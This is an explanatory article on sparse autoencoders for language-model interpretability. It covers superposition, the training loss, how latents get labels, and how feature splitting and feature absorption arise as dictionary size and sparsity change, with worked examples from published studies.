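# Feature splitting and feature absorption in sparse autoencoders, and whether dictionary entries are a model's concepts

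## Activations, sparse autoencoders and dictionary entries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Many of the entries look like concepts: one responds to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences. But the dictionary depends on how researchers make it. When they enlarge it, several narrower entries often replace a broad one. This is called feature splitting. In feature absorption, an entry for something general does not activate on some of its instances because a more specific entry covers them. Both effects matter to whether the entries are the model's own concepts or products of the method.

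### Activation vectors and the directions in them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At any point in that series, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The later layers compute only from these vectors, so any information they use about the text must be encoded there.

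A neuron is one position in the list, and its number usually does not stand for just one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, most of them, like Bricken's group, at the AI company Anthropic. It has two parts. One is the linear representation hypothesis: the model represents each feature, meaning each property of the input that it keeps track of, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum,

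$$\mathbf{x} \approx a_1\mathbf{v}_1 + a_2\mathbf{v}_2 + a_3\mathbf{v}_3 + \dots$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The famous evidence is older and concerns word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen".

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from the weak version, that some features are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a feature that isn't a direction was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues prefer to state the claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time.

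Their survey also describes a case showing that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the feature. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a known property from the activations, on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for black against white stones were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% on the same model and boards.

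### More features than dimensions

The other part of the explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has use for many more properties than that. It can represent them all if their directions overlap.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number $h = a_1 - a_2$. A readout can estimate the first feature as $\max(h, 0)$ and the second as $\max(-h, 0)$. It is wrong only when both features are present, because $h$ is then zero. If each feature occurs independently 1% of the time, this readout recovers about 99% of the variance in each. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are. Recovering both features this well therefore requires rare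 features and a readout that sets negative values to zero.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions spread out as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

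### The equations

Each activation vector may be a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are unknown, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to learn them from the activation vectors alone.

The version that Bricken and colleagues used has two steps. An encoder computes one number for each entry in the dictionary. Following common usage, the entries are latents here, and $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$:

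$$f_i = \max\big(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big)$$

The weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ measure how far the vector points in a certain direction, $c_i$ sets how much of that it takes before the latent fires, and the maximum turns every negative result into zero. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. A decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

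Each decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum, called the L1 penalty, penalizes total activity, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. The length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ is fixed because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can write the same vector in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favors the sparse ones.

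Neither term in the training loss depends on meaning or on how the model later uses the vector. The finding that latents so often make sense to human readers is therefore surprising.

### A vector rebuilt from two latents

Take an activation vector of just two numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (3, 2)$, and a dictionary of three latents with these directions and invented labels: $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ for text about dogs, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1)$ for French, $\mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$ for computer code. Let the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, set the offset $\mathbf{b}$ to zero and every $c_i$ to $-0.1$. The encoder gives

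$$f_1 = 3 - 0.1 = 2.9, \qquad f_2 = 2 - 0.1 = 1.9, \qquad f_3 = \max(0,\,-3.4 - 0.1) = 0$$

and the decoder returns $2.9\,(1,0) + 1.9\,(0,1) = (2.9, 1.9)$. Two latents are active and the reconstruction is close. The squared error is 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.048, so the loss is 0.068.

If we add a fourth latent whose direction, roughly $(0.83, 0.55)$, points along $\mathbf{x}$, and choose encoder weights so that it alone fires on this input, at about 3.5, the squared error falls to 0.01 and the penalty to 0.035, for a loss of 0.045. If French texts about dogs are common enough to justify an entry, training will tend to produce this dictionary. The latent for "French text about dogs" then fires on this input, while the separate latents for "dogs" and "French" do not. Researchers call this merger feature composition. The vector is still $(3, 2)$, and the model that produced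 it has not changed.

### What the researcher chooses

The example depended on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same one-layer model. For Pythia-70m, a small open model whose activation vectors have 512 numbers, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses a ready-made dictionary of 32,768 latents. Shi and colleagues stress that this size is a setting, distinct from the unknown number of features in the model.

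Researchers also choose the level of sparsity, which they report as L0, the average number of latents that fire on an input. In the design above, they control it through $\lambda$. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and passes any value above it through unchanged. Researchers use these alternatives partly because the L1 penalty depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so it pushes activations below their proper size. The missing 0.1 in the example is an exaggerated case of this effect.

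The latents a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the text used to produce the activations. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, through their model and trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of the resulting vectors. A property that rarely occurs in the text is unlikely to get a latent.

A larger dictionary reconstructs better. With 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions, and with 131,072 latents and a low $\lambda$ they recovered 94.5%. But they did not regard reconstruction as decisive for choosing settings. They looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and tried one from information theory, but it did not track how interpretable the latents were. They then used a mixture of indicators, including inspection of the latents themselves.

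### How a latent gets its label

Training does not label the latents. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common.

One latent in the 4,096-entry dictionary fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest, so the label looks most accurate when judged by the passages that activate the latent most strongly. Bricken and colleagues had seen many neurons that seemed to have a single meaning until someone read the weaker activations, so they sampled evenly across the whole range of strengths. One of them scored latents and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which was which, on a scale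 up to 14. The median was 0 for neurons and 12 for samples from latents.

Nobody can do this by hand for 100,000 latents, so they also had the language model Claude 2 do it. Claude read 49 excerpts for each latent and wrote a short explanation. In a fresh conversation, it then predicted from the explanation alone how strongly the latent would fire on 60 other excerpts. Latents again scored much higher than neurons.

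As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their model's weights, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Claude's explanations had a higher median score on these latents than on those from the intact model. Many of these latents fired on only one particular token, which is easy to explain. A label can therefore predict a latent's firing very well and reveal almost nothing about what the model has learned. Interventions gave better evidence. When they set the Arabic latent to zero, which is called ablation, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, an effect the autoencoder was not trained to produce.

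Even this well-behaved latent failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in a random sample. Another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

### Latent, feature, concept

Bricken and colleagues call their dictionary entries features, as does much later work. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method to satellite data, uses "feature" and "latent" as synonyms and aims for each to respond to one concept a human can name. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses "the concepts" for the hidden variables that sparse coding assumes underlie the data. A footnote in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) instead reserves "feature" for what the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it.

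The footnote's usage is safer. A latent is a set of encoder weights and a decoder direction, produced by training an autoencoder. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any dictionary has an entry for it. The definition of a feature is itself unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as human-understandable properties, but that would exclude anything a network had discovered and people had not. They settled provisionally on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and acknowledged that this definition was slightly circular.

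A concept is a general category that a thinker or system applies to its instances. Someone with the concept of a dog applies it to labradors as well as poodles. If they never applied it to labradors, we might wonder what concept they had. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe that work on sparse autoencoders still lacks a principled definition of "concept". They propose treating a concept as a set of data points, so that the set a human has in mind can be compared with the set on which a latent fires.

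Without such a check, a label can easily turn into a claim about the model's concepts. Suppose a latent fires most strongly on passages about dogs, so somebody labels it "dog". The next person to use the dictionary calls it the dog feature, and a summary of their work reports that the model has a concept of dogs. All of that may be true, but nobody has added any evidence since the first step. For much the same reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength. The claim that a property can be read off the activations is weak. The claims that a direction is the one the model uses, and that changing it changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, are stronger. Each claim needs its own test.

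A dictionary's entries depend partly on how it was trained, which makes it harder to infer a feature of the model from a latent in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues published the contents of 90 dictionaries trained on two one-layer models that shared the same training data. Within each model, the weights stayed fixed while the entries changed from one dictionary to the next, so it is unclear what we can learn about the model from any one entry. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They leaned towards the first view because they found a close counterpart of the Arabic latent in the second model, with a correlation of 0.91. But Arabic script is an easy case because it has its own alphabet and is clearly distinct from other text, and they had chosen it partly for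 that reason.

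## Feature splitting as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues noticed feature splitting when they compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same one-layer model. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

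Two of the three were easy to label, since one fires mostly on letters inside base64 strings and the other mostly on digits. They raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of another digit much less. Bricken and colleagues traced this difference to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It combines neighboring digits into one token, so "8" followed by "9" becomes "89". Another digit token therefore almost never follows a lone digit, even in a random string.

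The third latent followed no obvious rule. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, so the researchers suspected that it picks out base64 strings that encode text in ASCII, a standard code for English letters and punctuation. Its strongest examples did contain stretches that decode to ASCII, while none of the strongest examples for the other two latents did.

Latents for common words also split. The 512-entry dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which favors generic continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text favors "dataset" and "classifier", while one for "the" in abstract algebra favors "quotient" and "subgroup". An even larger dictionary has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Like the ablation of the Arabic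 latent, these differences in prediction are evidence about the model itself, which seems to treat the contexts differently.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of "true features", which training would find if the dictionary were unlimited. Many of these would sit in tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. Any feature for a period, for example, should make a space and a capital letter more likely. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each member of a cluster its own, so it covers the cluster with one broader latent. If this is right, a small dictionary summarizes a large one, the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems, and splitting stops once every true feature has its own latent.

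### Splitting in terms of sets

Zhang and colleagues define splitting by the inputs on which latents fire. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate a broad latent in a small dictionary, and $A_1, \dots, A_r$ the sets that activate the narrower latents in a larger one. The broad latent has split if

$$A \approx A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_r, \qquad A_j \cap A_l \approx \varnothing \quad \text{for } j \neq l.$$

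The narrower latents together cover what the broad one covered. They overlap little because the autoencoder is trained to be sparse, and any input in an overlap would activate two latents when one might be enough.

The base64 case fits this only roughly, because a letter inside a string that encodes ASCII text matches the descriptions of two of the three latents. Bricken and colleagues also traced latents for technical writing across three dictionary sizes, linking pairs whose activations on the same tokens had a similarity above about 0.4. The links did not form a tree, because some narrower latents were linked to more than one broad latent. The larger dictionary had therefore merged latents as well as split them.

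### Counting splits with a probe

Researchers can count splits inside a single dictionary if they can label the property being split. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a token as that property. They worked mainly with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its small open model Gemma 2 2B.

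Their method is k-sparse probing. They train a linear probe on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and pick the $k$ latents with the largest weights. A second probe then has to predict the letter from those $k$ latents alone. Its score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that really start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that the probe flags):

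$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

They then allow one more latent. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count a split, because the extra latent carries a substantial part of the property.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, trained on the model's earliest layer with an L0 of 105, a probe using a single latent identifies tokens that start with "N" about as well as a probe using several. For "L", the probe's score jumps when it can use two latents instead of one. In the passages that activate them, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L", which explains the jump.

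Chanin and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold by looking at cases like this one, where the jump was between 0.05 and 0.1. If neither latent ever fires wrongly and the two together catch every instance, adding the second latent raises F1 by 0.03 when it covers about 6% of the instances. A latent for one particular word starting with "L" would cover far less, so the measure misses splits that small. It also needs a label in advance, so nobody could have used it to discover the ASCII latent without first suspecting that distinction. And because it uses one dictionary at a time, it doesn't show that a smaller dictionary would have had one latent for both kinds of "L".

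Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0 across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Splitting therefore depends on L0 as well as dictionary size.

### Why the loss favors narrower latents

A small example shows why features split. Let the activation vector be $(1, 0.5)$ for a base64 letter and $(1, -0.5)$ for a base64 digit. The first coordinate is what they share, and the second is what distinguishes them. We use the earlier loss with $\lambda = 0.01$ and ignore the slight shrinkage of activations.

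One broad latent along $(1, 0)$ reconstructs both vectors as $(1, 0)$. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.01, so the loss is 0.26. Two narrow latents, one along each vector, leave no error. The active one has activation $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.118$, so the loss is just the penalty, about 0.011.

A person might prefer a third dictionary, with one latent for base64 in general along $(1,0)$ and two more for the differences, along $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. This also reconstructs both vectors perfectly, but two latents now fire on every token, with activations of 1 and 0.5, so the loss is 0.015. That is higher than with just two latents, one along each vector, because two sides of a rectangle are together longer than its diagonal. This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a stricter result, that no optimal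 dictionary contains both a general latent and a specific one that fires only alongside it.

A dictionary with only 512 latents has a broad base64 latent because an additional latent would save more elsewhere. Splitting the base64 latent would save about 0.25 on each base64 token, but those tokens are a small share of the text. How early a latent splits depends on the saving per token times the frequency of those tokens.

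The penalties for the two perfect reconstructions in the example differ by $0.38\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ favors the narrow latents more strongly. This agrees with the finding on first letters. The Gemma Scope autoencoders use JumpReLU, and their penalty counts active latents instead of summing their activations, but either penalty is smaller for one active latent than for two.

### One latent for every ray

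Dorrell also shows that, under an L1 penalty, splitting ends with one latent per data point. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same activation vector, replacing them on that vector with a single latent in the direction of their combined contribution lowers the penalty, as it did for French texts about dogs. With enough latents, we can do this for every vector in the data, and no dictionary of any size has a lower loss than the result.

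A narrower dictionary usually does equally well. Each latent contributes along a ray, a half-line that starts at the offset $\mathbf{b}$. Two vectors on the same ray differ only in how strongly the latent has to fire, so one latent can reconstruct both. The number of latents needed is therefore the number of rays needed to pass through all the data.

That number depends on the position of the offset $\mathbf{b}$. When the penalty is close to zero, the best position is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross. The offset ended up in the middle, and only four latents fired, one for each arm. If the offset had been at the tip of one arm, the points on the two perpendicular arms would all have been in different directions from it, and four latents would not have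 been enough.

The penalty strength also limits how many latents are useful. Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$ times the total activation. Suppose a vector's reconstruction is off by a distance $r$, and a new latent points along the error and fires on this vector by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The squared error falls by about $2r\varepsilon$ and the penalty rises by $2\lambda\varepsilon$, so the new latent lowers the loss only if $r > \lambda$. Vectors within $\lambda$ of the offset therefore get no latent, and once every reconstruction is within $\lambda$ of its target, further latents can't lower the loss.

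A heavier penalty thus reduces the number of latents at which growth stops, although Chanin and colleagues saw more splitting in sparser dictionaries. The two results are compatible because Dorrell's concerns the size beyond which adding latents no longer helps, while Chanin and colleagues used dictionaries of fixed sizes, presumably far below that point. In those dictionaries, a heavier penalty raises the loss for describing a token with several latents at once.

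Dorrell's limit counts against the conjecture about true features. Suppose a model has ten features, each either present or absent, and the offset is at the point where none is present. Ten latents would describe this model completely. But the ten features can combine in 1,023 ways, and each combination lies on its own ray. The widest useful dictionary therefore has 1,023 latents, one per combination, and only ten of them represent an original feature occurring alone. If the features also vary in strength relative to one another, the number of rays is limited only by the number of data points. An unlimited dictionary trained with the L1 loss would therefore grow past the idealized set, even if that set existed.

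This argument doesn't predict how the dictionaries people train will behave. Even in their largest dictionary, Bricken and colleagues had about 60,000 activation vectors per latent, which is far from one latent per ray. Dorrell also shows that independent features can remain separate in a dictionary too small to list their combinations. Finally, the argument lets each activation take whatever value is best for its vector, whereas a real encoder must compute it from one weighted sum and a threshold, and this difference turns out to matter.

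### Categories and continuous ranges

The boundary between the two base64 latents corresponds to a distinction in the text, because letters and digits are different kinds of character. Other properties vary continuously. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how sparse autoencoders scale when some features are manifolds, meaning that their possible values form a continuous shape, such as a circle, in the space of activation vectors.

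In one experiment, autoencoders with different numbers of latents were trained to reconstruct points on a circle. Each latent fires on an arc. The arcs are shorter with 24 latents than with 8, and the loss keeps falling slightly until there are dozens. This pattern, called tiling, resembles the splitting of a category, but the arcs have no natural borders, so a larger dictionary could place all of them elsewhere and work just as well.

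Contrast this with a feature that is simply present or absent. Without a latent, Michaud and colleagues assign it a loss of 1 whenever it occurs. With one latent the loss drops to $\lambda$, and a second latent gains nothing. Extra capacity then goes to the next most frequent feature, which is how a larger dictionary comes to include things that a smaller one missed entirely. (This picture assumes that each latent serves only one feature, so it excludes the combinations in Dorrell's limit from the start.)

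Tiling could be costly, because latents spent on a common manifold are not available for rare features. To see how costly, Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most frequent feature occurs at a rate proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in step with the number of latents $N$. If it is smaller, the number found grows only as

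$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features. Even one manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

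Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifold. For points on the surface of spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, which is low enough to worry about. Every point in those tests was equally far from the center. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as the intensity of a real feature varies, the autoencoders no longer tiled the manifold, and the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in real models.

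By Dorrell's argument, the loss could still have gone down, since a circle with varying intensity has as many rays as one without. The encoder is probably why it didn't. With unit-length weights and a threshold of 0.45, a latent activates on vectors of length 0.5 that lie within about 26 degrees of its encoder direction. For vectors of length 2, the same threshold includes everything within 77 degrees. Latents that cover weak activations with little overlap would therefore overlap heavily on strong ones, and the penalty would apply to each active latent.

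Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in trained models. If many latents covered one small manifold, their decoder directions would be nearly parallel. In Gemma Scope dictionaries from the middle of the model, few latents had a near-parallel neighbor. Some dictionaries contained between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to another latent, but in the dictionary they examined more closely, all the neighbors were dead, meaning that they didn't fire on any of more than 250 million tokens. In a dictionary for the image model Inception-v1, a sizable fraction of latents had near-parallel neighbors, though these may just be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling occurs in trained models, and I don't think the evidence on either model could settle it.

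### Which splits are harmless

Chanin and colleagues describe the split between uppercase and lowercase "L" as "not necessarily problematic". Both latents are easy to find and label, and the distinction is useful for some purposes. Anyone who wants the letter regardless of case can add the two latents together. The split between letters and digits in base64 is similar, but those latents also predict different tokens, which suggests that the model uses the distinction.

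The hundred latents for "the" are more of a nuisance. Each may have a good label, but someone who searches the dictionary for "the" and stops at the first match will find only one of the hundred. That could be a serious mistake for a researcher who wants to monitor or remove a property. The usual scores are little help in detecting the problem because, as Shi and colleagues note, an autoencoder can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

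Tiles are worse, because a label such as "values around here" could lead a reader to assume a category where the model may have only a range. A dictionary close to Dorrell's limit would be worse still, because its latents would describe particular combinations of features, and a label for one combination would be little help in interpreting any other.

Even when a split is harmless, no single entry in this dictionary corresponds to the model's general concept of the letter "L", if it has one. A reader can recover the concept as the union of two entries, but has to know that the two belong together, and nothing in the autoencoder's loss links them. The two entries must also cover every instance of the concept between them, and Chanin and colleagues found that for first letters, the entries often miss some.

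## Feature absorption of general features by specific ones

Latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000 latents, L0 of 59) seems to detect tokens that start with "S", and has an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier. But when Chanin and colleagues ran it on a series of such tokens, it fired on all of them except "short".

The model can spell "short". Chanin and colleagues gave it prompts containing a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and took the activation vector at that word. A linear probe on this vector also identifies the first letter of "short" correctly, so the vector contains information that latent 6510 fails to detect.

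Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of 6510's. But 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as 6510 would have.

That geometric result doesn't show whether the model uses this part of the vector. Chanin and colleagues tested this by ablating the latents one at a time and measuring how strongly the model still favored the right letter. Their score is the logit of the correct letter (the raw number the model assigns to it as the next token) minus the mean logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the "starts with S" component from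 1085's contribution and ablated only the rest, the score did not change significantly. So the model's answer for "short" depends on the general direction, which in this dictionary comes from the latent for one particular word.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption because the latent for "short" has absorbed the general direction. Bricken and colleagues found a gap in their Arabic latent at the prefix "al-", which may be another case.

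### Four features and four latents

The true features of Gemma 2 2B are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues also made synthetic data with known features. Each vector has 50 numbers and is the sum of up to four features, which are perpendicular directions of length 1. Feature 0 is present in 25% of the vectors and the other three in 5% each. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 100 million of these vectors, using four latents and an L1 penalty.

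When the four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each. Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, so that feature 1 still occurred 5% of the time but only when feature 0 was present. In the same way, "short" occurs only where "starts with S" is true. This makes feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child.

The latents for the two independent features didn't change. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. The child's latent still fired at the right times, but its decoder direction became the sum of the parent and child directions. The dictionary had a latent for every feature and the feature directions didn't overlap, so neither a shortage of latents nor superposition can explain why the parent's latent stopped firing in those cases.

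### The proof

Chanin and colleagues explain the gap by the sparsity penalty. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the parent's direction and $\mathbf{c}$ the child's, perpendicular and of length 1. An activation vector is $\mathbf{p}$ when only the parent is present and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ when both are. Now consider a family of dictionaries in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

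$$\mathbf{e}_p = \mathbf{p} - \delta\mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{e}_c = \mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{d}_p = \mathbf{p}, \quad \mathbf{d}_c = \mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}.$$

On the vector $\mathbf{p}$, the parent's latent has activation 1 and the child's latent 0, which gives a perfect reconstruction. On $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, the parent's latent has activation $1 - \delta$ and the child's latent 1. The decoder returns

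$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c},$$

so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. Only the total activation changes. If both features are present with probability $P_{11}$ and the parent alone with probability $P_{10}$, the average total is

$$P_{11}(2 - \delta) + P_{10}.$$

In the synthetic data $P_{11} = 0.05$ and $P_{10} = 0.20$. Without absorption the average is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$, and with full absorption it is $0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$. The loss therefore falls steadily as $\delta$ rises to 1.

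There is a flaw in this sum. The decoder direction $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}$ has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is more than 1, and an L1 penalty is only meaningful if the lengths are fixed. With a direction of length 1, the child's latent has to fire more strongly by the same factor, and the average becomes

$$P_{11}\big(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\big) + P_{10}.$$

At $\delta = 1$ this is $0.05 \times 1.414 + 0.20 \approx 0.27$. The saving is then 0.03 instead of 0.05, but the average still falls throughout the range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, so the conclusion holds. The geometry is the same as that of the rectangle and its diagonal in the base64 example.

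If the penalty counts active latents, as in Gemma Scope, the correct figures for no absorption and full absorption are 0.30 and 0.25. Intermediate values of $\delta$ do not reduce this penalty, because both latents still fire.

The proof compares dictionaries only within this one family, and Chanin and colleagues state their conclusion on the assumption that the weights take this form. It doesn't show that full absorption beats every other possible dictionary, or that training will arrive at it. It also assumes strict nesting, constant strengths and a child that already has its own latent. Because of that last assumption, the proof explains why there are exceptions among words starting with "S" but can't predict which words they will be in a real dictionary, since it doesn't determine which words get their own latents.

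### Dorrell's condition

Dorrell starts from the other end and derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever its weights. One of them concerns pairs of latents. Take the child's activation $f_c$, with average $\mu_c$ over all inputs, and rescale it:

$$u_c = \frac{f_c - \mu_c}{\mu_c}.$$

This equals $-1$ when the child's latent is inactive and is larger when it is active. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two decoder directions. For a pair, the condition requires $-\cos\theta$ to lie between the smallest and largest values of $u_c$ on inputs where the parent's latent is inactive. The same must hold with parent and child swapped.

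In the synthetic data, a dictionary without absorption violates this condition. Its child latent fires on 5% of inputs with activation 1, so $\mu_c = 0.05$ and $u_c$ is either $-1$ or 19. On inputs where the parent latent does not fire, the child latent does not fire either, so $u_c = -1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, but in that case the two latents have the same direction and are one latent. At any other angle, some small change to the dictionary lowers the loss.

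Absorption removes the violation. When the parent's latent is silent, the child's latent can now fire, so $u_c$ runs from $-1$ to 19 and every angle is allowed. The parent's latent fires on 20% of inputs, and its rescaled activation runs from $-1$ to 4 when the child's latent is silent, which also allows every angle. Splitting the parent completely into mutually exclusive narrow latents would also remove the violation.

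Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has a latent for dogs and none for labradors, a related condition on the reconstruction error forces some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the model represents the two at right angles. A general latent can therefore have a distorted direction as well as gaps in where it activates.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a sparse autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The test covered about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or 14 million pairs, and found no violations on the kind of web text used in training. It did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these tended to be hierarchical. For example, one latent fires rarely in English, on French loanwords, but widely in French text, including every time a grammatical latent for words like "as" fires.

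This fits the theory, but the test is lenient. Two nearly perpendicular directions pass if, on a single input, the child's latent fires above its average while the parent's latent is silent. The result on English text therefore rules out strict nesting but does not show how often general latents have gaps. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. Dorrell derives it, like the limit on wide dictionaries, for an L1 penalty with no encoder to restrict the activations.

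### Partial absorption

In real activations features vary in strength, and most hierarchies have exceptions. Chanin and colleagues added each complication to their synthetic data.

They first let the parent's strength vary around 1. The parent's latent then responded to the same parent in very different ways, depending on whether the child was there:

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Activation of parent's latent | Activation of child's latent |
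|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent has learned a fixed mixture of one part child to about 0.78 parts parent, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$. Because the parent's strength varies while the mixture is fixed, the parent's latent adds what is missing, which is 0.22 at full strength and 0.12 at 0.90. At 0.75 the mixture already contains slightly too much of the parent, so the parent's latent doesn't activate. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. When the child is present, the activation of the parent's latent measures only how much the parent's strength exceeds the fixed share in the mixture.

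They then let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present. Absorption was weaker than under strict nesting but did not disappear. The outcome also depends on the penalty, since in a similar synthetic setup with the same 5% of exceptions, a penalty four times as heavy stops the parent's latent from firing at all.

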